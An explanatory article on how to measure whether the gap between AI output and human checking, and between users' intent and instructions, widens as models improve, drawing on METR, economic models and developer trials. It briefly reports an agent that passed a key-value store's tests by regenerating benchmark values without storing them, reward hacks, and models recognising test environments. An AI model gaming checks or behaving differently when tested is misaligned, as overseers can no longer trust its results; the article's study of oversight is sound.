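# Measuring whether the verification gap and the intent gap widen as AI models improve

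## What are the verification gap and the intent gap, and why might they widen?

The verification gap is the difference between how much output AI systems produce and how much of it people can reliably check. The intent gap is the difference between what a person wants and what their instructions specify. Researchers discuss both mainly in connection with software, where people already hand whole pieces of work to AI systems. The gaps may widen as models improve because a more capable model does more per request, so people may check a smaller share of the result and state a smaller share of what they want.

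Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to add a feature that lets customers save a basket for later. An agent is an AI system that plans a piece of work, writes the code, runs tests and tries again, often without human help. Half an hour later the agent returns 2,000 lines of code as a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project, which colleagues can discuss and review before the merge. The delegated task runs from the engineer's instruction until someone accepts the result.

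Reading 2,000 lines closely might take a full day, and the engineer has an hour. Whatever the engineer leaves unread, or reads too fast to catch a mistake, belongs to the verification gap. The request also left out many details, such as how long to keep a basket, whether saved items keep their old price, and what to do when one sells out, so the agent had to decide them itself. Those choices belong to the intent gap, and would even if the engineer read every line.

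Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need to do a task without AI. It measures how much work the 2,000 lines represent, regardless of the machine's speed. The idea is central to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of what agents can do by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. These times are probably overestimates, because the contractors know less about the surrounding project than someone who works on it every day. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the basket feature might represent three days of human-equivalent time but take the agent half an hour. A model generation is a major release of a model family, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, and serves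 as one step on the time axis of a trend.

Other sources use similar phrases with different meanings. Sonar, a code-checking firm, uses "verification gap" for the mismatch between developers' distrust of AI code and their habits of checking it. In its survey of more than 1,100 developers, reported in LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), 96% said they do not fully trust AI code. In machine learning, papers such as *The Future of Facts* (2026) use "generation-verification gap" for the difference between a model's ability to produce answers and its own ability to check them, with no human reviewer involved.

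### The argument from costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a formal argument that checking will fall behind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.) They place all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and give each task *i* two costs. In the simpler version of their model the cost to automate is

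c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C stands for computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The cost to verify is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

where w is the wage, S_nm is the stock of experience that human checkers have built up, and t_fb is the feedback latency, meaning the time until it becomes clear whether the work was right. A compiler exposes some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment can take years to prove good or bad. The saved basket has parts of both kinds. A crash will show up in testing, but a flaw that occasionally shows one customer another customer's basket may not surface until months after release.

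An agent takes over a task once c_A falls below the wage. People can afford to check a task if c_H is below B, the most that anyone will pay for checking it. Write m_A for the share of tasks that agents can do for less than the wage, and m_H for the share that people can afford to check. The "measurability gap" is then

Δm = m_A − m_H

More computing power lowers c_A for every task, so m_A rises towards 1, but computing power does not appear in the formula for c_H. Checking becomes cheaper only if wages fall, feedback comes sooner or checkers gain experience. Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink, because people gain it by doing routine work, which agents take over first. For example, a junior engineer who has only ever delegated shopping baskets may not know where they break, because engineers learn that by building them. On this account, m_H can fall while m_A rises.

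Catalini and colleagues present a theoretical model. They choose the shapes of the two curves, take w and B as given, and estimate none of the quantities from data. The widening follows almost directly from leaving computing power out of c_H, and they describe ways it could get back in, through monitoring tools that shorten the feedback latency or practice with AI simulations that builds experience faster. Whether the gap widens therefore depends on whether those forces can keep up with the fall in c_A, which the algebra alone can't show. Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, supports the claim of a widening gap with two trends from the paper. Coding tools went from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, and the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling. Both trends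 concern production and give no evidence about how much people can check.

Δm is a net figure, the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, but only 20% of tasks fall in both groups. Δm is 10 percentage points, yet the tasks that agents can do cheaply and nobody can afford to check make up 40% of the total, because spare capacity to check one kind of work can't be used to check another. Catalini and colleagues make the same point and treat the larger quantity, which they write as m_A − s_v, as the one that drives risk. In this example, m_A is the 60% and s_v, the "verifiable share", is the 20% overlap.

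Others have reached a similar view without a formal model. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, finds that code generation outpaces human capacity to audit it, but gives no rate. According to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), reliably verifying a coding agent's solution has become harder than producing one, the reverse of a classical intuition in computing. The team's experiments concern the automatic checks that grade models during training, so they are only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

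### Why checked work can still be wrong

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the intent gap as the distance between what a user means and what a program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A human programmer would know from context which to choose, or would ask. A language model typically writes the version that keeps one copy, and the code looks right even if the user wanted the other one.

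Lahiri's definition covers both ordinary bugs, where a program fails to do something the instructions plainly required, and choices the instructions never settled. For measurement, it is better to separate the two, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper uses "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and the requirements they have stated, which is the intent gap in the narrower sense given at the start. It uses "evaluation gap" for cases where a test suite accepts a program that breaks the stated requirements, a gap that better checking can in principle close.

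The requirement gap has several sources. People omit things, as the engineer did with sold-out items. They use ambiguous words such as "later", which might mean this evening or next year. Their demands can conflict, for instance if baskets must load instantly and also show up-to-date stock. What they want also changes, often because they have seen the system working. Krentsel and colleagues describe someone who only realises that refunds need human approval after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.

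Better checking does not help with any of this, because work is checked against the requirements, and the fault lies in the requirements. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test. It had noticed that the benchmark used predictable values, and its code regenerated them on the fly without storing anything. The specification did not require the store to keep the values its users supply, presumably because nobody thought this needed stating. The test conditions also did not resemble real use, where values are arbitrary, a further fault that Krentsel and colleagues call a "model gap".

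Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification matches what the user wants. In a case that Lahiri reports, GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets those requirements. An automated test of the specification caught the omission in this case, but according to Lahiri, only the user can generally judge whether a specification is correct.

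The argument that the intent gap will widen is less formal than the one about costs. Early coding assistants suggested a few lines at a time, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion, which regularly added information about what the developer wanted. Agents now build whole features from a brief prompt. If prompts stay about as long while tasks grow, each prompt will probably settle a smaller share of the decisions its task requires. That inference seems plausible to me, but its assumption may not hold, because people may well write longer prompts for bigger tasks.

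### Oversight that people could provide and oversight they do provide

Both gaps described so far concern what people can check or have said. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) offers a scheme that treats what people actually do separately. The paper is about the use of AI in AI research, but the scheme also applies to other delegated work. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing output for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, which takes expertise, time and tools. The oversight gap is the demand minus the oversight achieved.

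An oversight gap can open even when an organization has the capacity for oversight. Suppose a company's code stores customers' data, so changes to it need a careful reading by someone who knows the system. The company employs two such people, and either could free up a day, but one of them skims the pull request for twenty minutes and approves it. Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons this happens. A record of shrinking review time could therefore reflect a loss of ability or just a loss of effort, and the remedies would be quite different.

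Chan and colleagues see several ways for the oversight gap to grow. Agents produce more work for review per hour. Staff who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it, which is close to the argument about experience in the cost model. Faster progress may also raise the stakes of each decision, and so the demand for oversight. Chan and colleagues look at changes in this demand rather than its absolute level, since different organisations would trade safety against speed differently. Changes are also what we need to measure a trend.

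### Reasons the gaps might narrow

More capable systems may make fewer mistakes, so their work may need less checking. This is probably the strongest reason for optimism about the verification gap, though an increase in the amount of work can cancel the benefit. If errors per line halve while the number of lines triples, total errors rise by half. The remaining errors may also take more effort to deal with. In a note for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measure expects that an AI needing half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

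Agents also leave fuller records than people do. Chan and colleagues point to logs and written chains of reasoning, which can make an agent's work easier to audit than a person's. They also point to continuous monitoring, which few employees would tolerate. Automation frees human hours for review, although an organisation may prefer to use them to produce more. Automated checking could add a great deal of capacity, if the checking system does not miss the same errors as the system it checks.

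For the intent gap, the hope is that models get better at guessing what people mean. There is some evidence of this from older models. Lahiri reports that GPT-4 wrote markedly better formal conditions from plain-language descriptions than GPT-3.5 did. Better guessing narrows the gap in Lahiri's broad sense, because the program ends up closer to what the user meant. It doesn't narrow the gap in the narrower sense, because the instructions leave just as many decisions unsettled. The user still benefits when the agent settles more of those decisions the way the user wanted, but a count of unsettled decisions would not show this.

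Getting people to state more of what they want would narrow the gap in both senses. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) proposes that teams agree on their intent and write it down before an agent builds anything. Burns and colleagues call for models that ask users about ambiguities and hidden assumptions. A system called TiCoder already does something like this. It generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they produce different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. But the tasks were small benchmark problems, and he notes that generating enough alternative programs becomes expensive for large blocks of code.

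## What would count as evidence that a gap is widening?

A drop in average review time isn't enough to show that the verification gap is widening. Suppose the engineers at the online shop spent 40 minutes reviewing the average pull request last year and spend 25 now, with a newer model. They may have started skimming, in which case the gap has probably widened. But the time could also have dropped because the agent writes clearer code, someone installed a tool that catches routine mistakes, or people began splitting their requests into smaller pieces.

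A usable trend first needs a quantity that means the same thing at every step. "Reviewing" might cover only the minutes a pull request is open on someone's screen, or it might include running the code and repairing it. Either definition works if the company uses it consistently. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may count anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit as human review. Changing the measurement can also shift a trend by itself. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks behind its time-horizon series, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR could detect this effect because it ran old models on the new tasks. A company that redefines reviewing could make a similar comparison by recording it under both definitions for a few months.

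The shop also needs records from before the change. If review times were already falling when people wrote all the code, the agent may have caused little of the drop. Human-written code remains a useful comparison after the change because, as Chan and colleagues point out, existing checks may catch human errors more reliably than AI errors. When comparing model generations, the shop can use the earlier model as the baseline. Companies retire old models, but if the shop saves the old model's output, an engineer can still review a 2025 pull request in 2027.

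Each piece of work needs a label for the model that produced it. Assigning this label is hard because people and agents often write parts of the same file. The label should also cover the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, because the same model can score differently in different scaffolds.

The last requirement is an estimate of the uncertainty in the measured change. Suppose someone plants 50 errors in code from each of two models, and reviewers find 30 in the older model's code and 25 in the newer one's. The detection rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers find, has fallen from 60% to 50%. With samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 29 points to a rise of about 9, so the true rate may not have fallen. With 400 planted errors per model, the same ten-point fall would be hard to attribute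 to chance. These calculations treat each error as an independent trial, so the real uncertainty is larger if, for example, one tired reviewer accounts for a dozen of the misses.

### Calendar time, model releases or capability

Calendar time is the easiest horizontal axis to use because almost every record has a date. It also suits a manager planning next year's staffing. But it doesn't separate the effects of a new model from those of other things that changed that year, such as hiring, deadlines and review rules.

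Plotting the gap against model releases isolates the model's effect in an experiment, because the experimenter decides which model runs. In field data, release dates are a poor measure of capability. Some of the shop's engineers switch on the first day and others months later, so the work done in the month after a release comes from a mixture of models. Capability also rises unevenly, since one release may be a minor update and the next a large jump.

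People inside AI companies often work with models that nobody outside can use. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it included still-unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. If Anthropic sorted its code reviews by public release date, it would attribute some of them to the wrong model.

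A capability score avoids the problem of unequal steps. The best-known one is METR's time horizon, which METR gets by running each model six times on each of its tasks and fitting a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human-equivalent time of a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes it, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. A horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks and has nothing to do with how long the agent runs. It also doesn't mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR.

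*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that METR now measures horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that the horizon had doubled around every seven months since 2019. METR needed the harder tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set.

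Individual points in this series are rough. In a note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a score uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. At the current pace, scores double every 3.6 months, so this uncertainty may be as large as the difference between two successive models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Plotting detection rates against such noisy scores will tend to flatten the trend, so a real decline could look weaker than it is.

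The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with a more realistic treatment of the human completion times, which METR had taken as exactly known. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the slope on a logarithmic scale, so it would do little harm to a gap trend. The analysis could not rule out that METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which might bias the trend.

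Equal distances on the axis may still not represent equal gains. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If detection rates barely moved over the first increase and fell sharply over the second, that would not show that checking suddenly became harder at half an hour, because the models would have barely changed over the first increase.

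The score may also measure the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human times come from a small and biased sample. All of the original tasks could be scored automatically, for instance, and very few penalized a single mistake. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records of real work. At 80% reliability, models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that difference arises because METR times people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

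These objections matter more for the verification gap than for most uses of the score, because the gap is likely to be widest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR has begun to test such work by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, though Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Such grades can rank models but can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

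Other scales draw on more kinds of tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. But a broader score doesn't necessarily reflect real work more closely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

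The shop doesn't need to choose one axis in advance. If it stores the date and exact model version with each pull request, it can add a capability score later. Storing the version is better than storing the score, because METR revises its estimates and may take months to publish one. After the May 2026 update, for example, METR's series still had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

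### Fixed panels and field records

In a fixed panel, the same reviewers check successive models' work on the same tasks. A panel for the verification gap might have 40 coding tasks and a dozen engineers, who review the code without knowing which model wrote it. If they miss more errors in the newer model's code, changes in hiring or deadlines can't be the reason.

A reviewer who has already seen the saved basket will review it better the second time, whichever model wrote it. Using new reviewers for each model avoids this, but people differ in skill and, as Chan and colleagues note, human performance is less reproducible than AI performance. The best remedy is to test the old and new models in the same period and assign reviewers to them at random.

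METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to this design. In this pilot, participants each had eight hours of active human time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. (METR's trials with software developers instead randomise whether people may use AI at all.) The pilot measured how fast people produce work, and one task and two models are too few to show a trend. But if researchers counted the errors that participants caught, the same set-up would work for measuring how well people check work.

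Models can also behave differently because they are being tested. In METR's *Notes*, researchers examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. If a model recognises the panel as artificial, it may work more carefully there than in the shop's own code.

The most serious limitation of a fixed panel here is that its tasks stay the same size. The main argument for a widening gap is that people hand over larger pieces of work as models improve. Reviewers might do better on all 40 tasks with each new model while the shop's real pull requests grow much larger than any task in the panel.

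Field records do include that growth. These are records of ordinary work, such as a company's pull requests or the session logs behind Anthropic's study of how people use its agents. Their drawback is that the tasks, users and review rules all change along with the model. Cautious engineers may adopt agents a year after enthusiastic ones, and the company may stop requiring a second reviewer the same month it upgrades the model. People also give a model harder work as they come to trust it, so its error rate can stay flat while it improves a great deal.

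Splitting the records into classes helps distinguish a real change from a change in the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided, and reports the results by task length. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A shift towards shorter tasks could not produce both rises, but a shift in the kind of task could, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

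### How the mix of tasks can reverse a trend

If tasks aren't split by length, the average verification ratio can move in the opposite direction from the ratios for short and long tasks. The verification ratio is the human time spent checking divided by a stated measure of generation, here human-equivalent time. For example, model A does 90 short tasks with a ratio of 0.2 and 10 long ones with a ratio of 1.0. Its successor, model B, does 50 short tasks at 0.15 and 50 long ones at 0.8. The ratio falls for both short and long tasks, but the average across all tasks rises from 0.28 to 0.475 because model B does a larger share of long tasks.

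| | Generation A | Generation B |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90 at 0.2 | 50 at 0.15 |
| Long tasks | 10 at 1.0 | 50 at 0.8 |
| Average as recorded | 0.28 | 0.475 |
| Average with A's mix of tasks | 0.28 | 0.215 |
| Average with B's mix of tasks | 0.60 | 0.475 |

Checking takes proportionally less time in both classes of task, yet the recorded average rises by 70% because long tasks, which need more checking per hour of work, have gone from a tenth of the total to half.

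Fixed weights remove this effect. If A's mix is applied to both generations, B's average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.215, a fall of 23%. If B's mix is applied to both, the fall is 21%. A consumer price index similarly prices one shopping list in successive years. With A's mix as the fixed weights, the recorded rise of 0.195 is the sum of −0.065 from easier checking within each class and +0.26 from the change of mix.

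Fixed weights leave out tasks that generation A couldn't do, because those tasks have no weight in A's mix. The classes can also be too broad. If "long" meant ten hours for A and thirty for B, the weights would not account for some of the change in mix.

Whoever staffs the checking still needs the unadjusted figures, because the engineers must check the work that actually arrives. Suppose a short task represents one hour of human-equivalent time and a long one eight. Checking A's hundred tasks then takes 98 hours, and checking B's takes 327.5. The averages in the table understate this increase because they count long and short tasks equally. If the shop's reviewers have 150 hours in total, they can check everything A produces but less than half of what B produces. The verification gap has opened even though each kind of task became easier to check.

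The fixed-weight average shows whether a newer model's work is easier to check on the same tasks. Comparing the total hours of checking with the hours available shows whether people are keeping up.

### Early signs and late signs

Leading indicators change before the outcome they track, and lagging indicators change after it. Chan and colleagues treat capability tests as leading indicators of how much AI research companies could automate. Candidate leading indicators for the verification gap include the size of pull requests and the share that reviewers approve within a few minutes. A software company can measure these within days, but it is partly guessing that they matter, because quick approvals may turn out to be harmless.

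The escape rate, the number of errors per output that get past review, is much closer to what people care about. But errors are counted only after someone finds them, which tends to make the newest model look better than it is. Suppose ten errors per hundred pull requests escape review with both the old model and the new one. Half of them surface within three months and the rest within a year. If a team has used the old model's code for a year and the new model's for three months, it will have found ten errors per hundred pull requests from the old model and five from the new, so the escape rate will seem to have halved even though it hasn't changed.

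Counting only the errors found within three months for both models gives a fair comparison, but it leaves out flaws that take longer to surface, such as the one that shows a customer someone else's basket. The shop can only make this comparison if it knows when it found each error. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record these dates for a random sample of AI-generated work, along with each defect's severity and the kind of review the work had received.

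### When a measure becomes a target

A measure often stops being informative once people are rewarded or penalised based on it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If a company rewards long reviews, engineers can leave a pull request open over lunch. If it penalises teams for errors that get past review, the easiest response is to stop logging them. In both cases, the measured trend improves while the gap stays the same.

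Capability scores are open to the same pressure, because AI companies compete on them. Chan and colleagues mention test questions that leak into training data and companies that train on the tests. METR has people check suspicious runs by hand for "reward hacks", where a model earns the score without doing the task. Even without cheating, companies improve what they can measure. When Epoch AI analyzed whether progress had sped up, it found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which the companies had deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers. If a gap is plotted against such a score, the score may therefore overstate how good a new model is at work that people find hard to check.

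Pairing measures makes them harder to game. An engineer can raise the recorded review time by leaving a pull request open, but that won't help them find more planted errors. If review times rise while the share of planted errors found stays flat, the extra time probably isn't going into checking.

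## How does time spent checking compare with time spent generating?

The verification ratio is human checking time divided by generation time, and whether it appears to rise can depend on how generation time is measured. Suppose a task would take a skilled engineer four hours. One model completes it in 60 minutes and its successor in 10, and checking the result takes 30 minutes both times. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 3 if generation is measured in machine time, but stays at 0.125 if it is measured in human-equivalent time, the four hours the engineer would need.

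The ratio of checking time to machine time rises sixfold only because the machine has become faster. The engineer still checks the same amount of work in the same half hour, and running the old model on faster chips would also have raised the ratio. Human-equivalent time is the better denominator for tracking the verification gap, because the gap depends on how much work there is to check, which machine time measures poorly.

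The ratio of checking time to machine time is more useful for staffing. At a ratio of 0.5, a person who did nothing but check could keep up with two agents running nonstop. At a ratio of 3, one agent running nonstop would need three such people. With only one, finished work will wait unless the agent sits idle for most of the day, and people facing a long queue may start to skim.

Even the better ratio doesn't measure the gap by itself because, as with models A and B, the volume of work can outgrow the hours available for checking. Let W be the work that agents deliver in a day, in hours of human-equivalent time. Let H be the hours that people have for checking, and r the hours of checking that each hour of work needs. People can then check H / r hours of work, and whenever W is larger than that, the amount left over is

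U = W − H / r

If people have four hours a day for checking and r is 0.125, they can check 32 hours of work a day. If a faster model raises the daily output from 24 hours of work to 64, half of that output goes unchecked, even though r has not changed.

Time logs record how much checking the work received, which may be far less than it needed. For the saved basket, a close reading would have taken eight hours for 24 hours of work, a ratio of 0.33, but the log would record only the one hour the engineer spent, a ratio of 0.04.

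Accepting work unread makes this worse, because it lowers the recorded ratio while the gap grows. Suppose a team delegated ten four-hour tasks last month and spent 30 minutes checking each. This month it delegates forty, spends 30 minutes checking each of ten, and accepts the other thirty unread. The ratio falls from 0.125 to 0.031, as if the work had become easier to check, but nobody has looked at 120 hours of it. The team can avoid this mistake by recording coverage, the share of the work that anyone checked, and calculating the ratio for that share alone. The ratio then stays at 0.125, while coverage falls from 100% to 25%. Skimming is harder to detect, because a skimmed task still counts as checked.

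### What counts as checking

Timing only how long people spend reading code would miss much of the checking. In a developer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of respondents compared an agent's output against the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines and 38% relied on automated tests. A workable rule is to count any human time that would be saved by accepting the agent's work as delivered, including time spent reading, testing, rerunning and correcting it. Time spent on corrections should be logged separately because, unlike reading time, it suggests that the agent did poor work.

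Measurements of checking time should also include everyone who checks. One developer in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) complained that colleagues save time by producing code and documents with AI, while others spend disproportionately more time reviewing and correcting them. If only the person who prompted the agent logs their time, the ratio omits the time other people spend checking.

Checking time excludes the time a person waits for an agent and the time a pull request waits for review. The time between submission and approval is therefore a poor measure of checking time, though code-review records usually contain nothing better.

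Running agents in parallel complicates the measurement of both machine time and human time. If four agents each run for an hour at the same time and each result takes 30 minutes to check, the checking takes two hours. Machine time is one hour by the clock but four hours in total, so the ratio of checking time to generating time is either 2 or 0.5. The total is the better choice, because clock time would change if the same agents ran one after another. Human time should be measured by the clock, because an engineer who switches between four sessions for an hour has spent one hour, and adding up the sessions would make it four.

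### One task and two model generations

In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) measured checking time and machine time on the same task with an older and a newer model. They had three coding tools build a small note-taking application, first with Claude Sonnet 3.5 in April 2025 and then with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026. The testers followed a fixed checking procedure. They installed the application, tried its functions in a browser, ran scripts against its server, restarted it to see whether the notes survived, ran the agent's own tests and inspected the folders. If anything failed, they told the agent what was wrong and repeated the procedure.

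| Tool | Checking time (min:s), old → new model | Agent time (min:s), old → new model | Ratio to machine time, old → new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 14:00 → 3:51 | 17:38 → 2:44 | 0.79 → 1.41 |
| Cursor | 19:05 → 5:50 | 5:20 → 3:36 | 3.58 → 1.62 |
| Windsurf | 15:37 → 4:30 | 17:39 → 2:56 | 0.88 → 1.53 |

Checking time fell by about 70% with every tool. The ratio of checking time to machine time rose with Copilot and Windsurf, because their machine time fell by an even larger proportion. It fell with Cursor, which was already fast. Marceca and colleagues did not measure human-equivalent time, but it should be the same for both models because the application was the same. The ratio of checking time to human-equivalent time therefore fell by about 70% with all three tools.

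Most of this saving came from checking fewer times. The older model needed between 1.7 and 3.3 rounds of correction on average, depending on the tool, and the newer one needed almost none. Each pass took almost as long as before, averaging about 4 minutes 25 seconds with the old model and 4 minutes 15 seconds with the new one (checking time divided by the number of passes). A still better model could therefore save little more time on this task, unless people also shortened or skipped the final pass.

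The study shows that the amount of checking a task needs can fall sharply from one model generation to the next. But the application was small and of a familiar kind, the tools changed along with the model, and the testers may have become quicker with practice. The fixed procedure also prevented testers from skimming, and the task could not grow as the model improved.

### METR's developer trials

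Screen recordings from a randomised trial by METR in early 2025 show how developers divided their time when they used AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The tools are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Most of those who used it worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

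Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR's staff labelled 143 hours of recordings by activity, at a resolution of about ten seconds, then discarded recordings with technical faults, rule violations or large disagreements with the developers' own time reports. The remaining 84 hours included 44 tasks where developers could use AI. On those tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it.

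Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, so 9% of that time gives a rough verification ratio of 0.11, relative to the time the tasks would have taken without AI. The true ratio for AI-generated work was probably higher. The developers still wrote much of the code themselves, which adds to the denominator, and the 9% excludes testing and debugging, which were labeled separately. Dividing the 9% by the 4% would not give the ratio of checking time to machine time, because the 4% leaves out generation that happened while the developer was doing something else.

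Three quarters of developers in the trial reported reading every line of AI-generated code, which may have been feasible because each suggestion was short. The developers whose Cursor data METR could collect accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions. By contrast, 69% of respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents. The two groups of developers differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

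METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the real effect.

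The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. METR thinks AI saved more time than the raw figures show. The missing tasks would also distort a verification ratio, because they are the ones people most wanted to delegate. If people check such tasks more lightly, a trial without them would overstate how much people check agents' work.

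Some developers also struggled to report how long each task had taken because they worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running. The update gives total task times without a breakdown by activity, so it does not show whether the share of time spent checking changed since the first trial.

METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its employees had produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It measured each employee's active time by counting the ten-minute windows in which they had typed anything in any session. Each window counted only once, so running several agents in parallel did not inflate the total. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the employees' active time, depending on the person, so each hour of human-equivalent work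 received between about 5 and 40 minutes of human attention. The employee who spent the least time per hour of work also ran the most agents at once.

This attention includes prompting and leaves out any window in which someone read code without typing, so it can't be converted directly into checking time. The denominator is also uncertain. In the 34 cases METR could compare, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and usually too high. METR also told the model to count a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint, so work that nobody had read could count in full toward the denominator.

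### Choosing a denominator

Estimates of human-equivalent time based on the finished work can also be too high. In an analysis of engineers' work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI points out that people without AI would have built less or built something different. If an agent writes three functions where one would do, the estimate rises and the verification ratio falls, even though checking has not improved. This may happen in practice, since developers in METR's first trial produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI.

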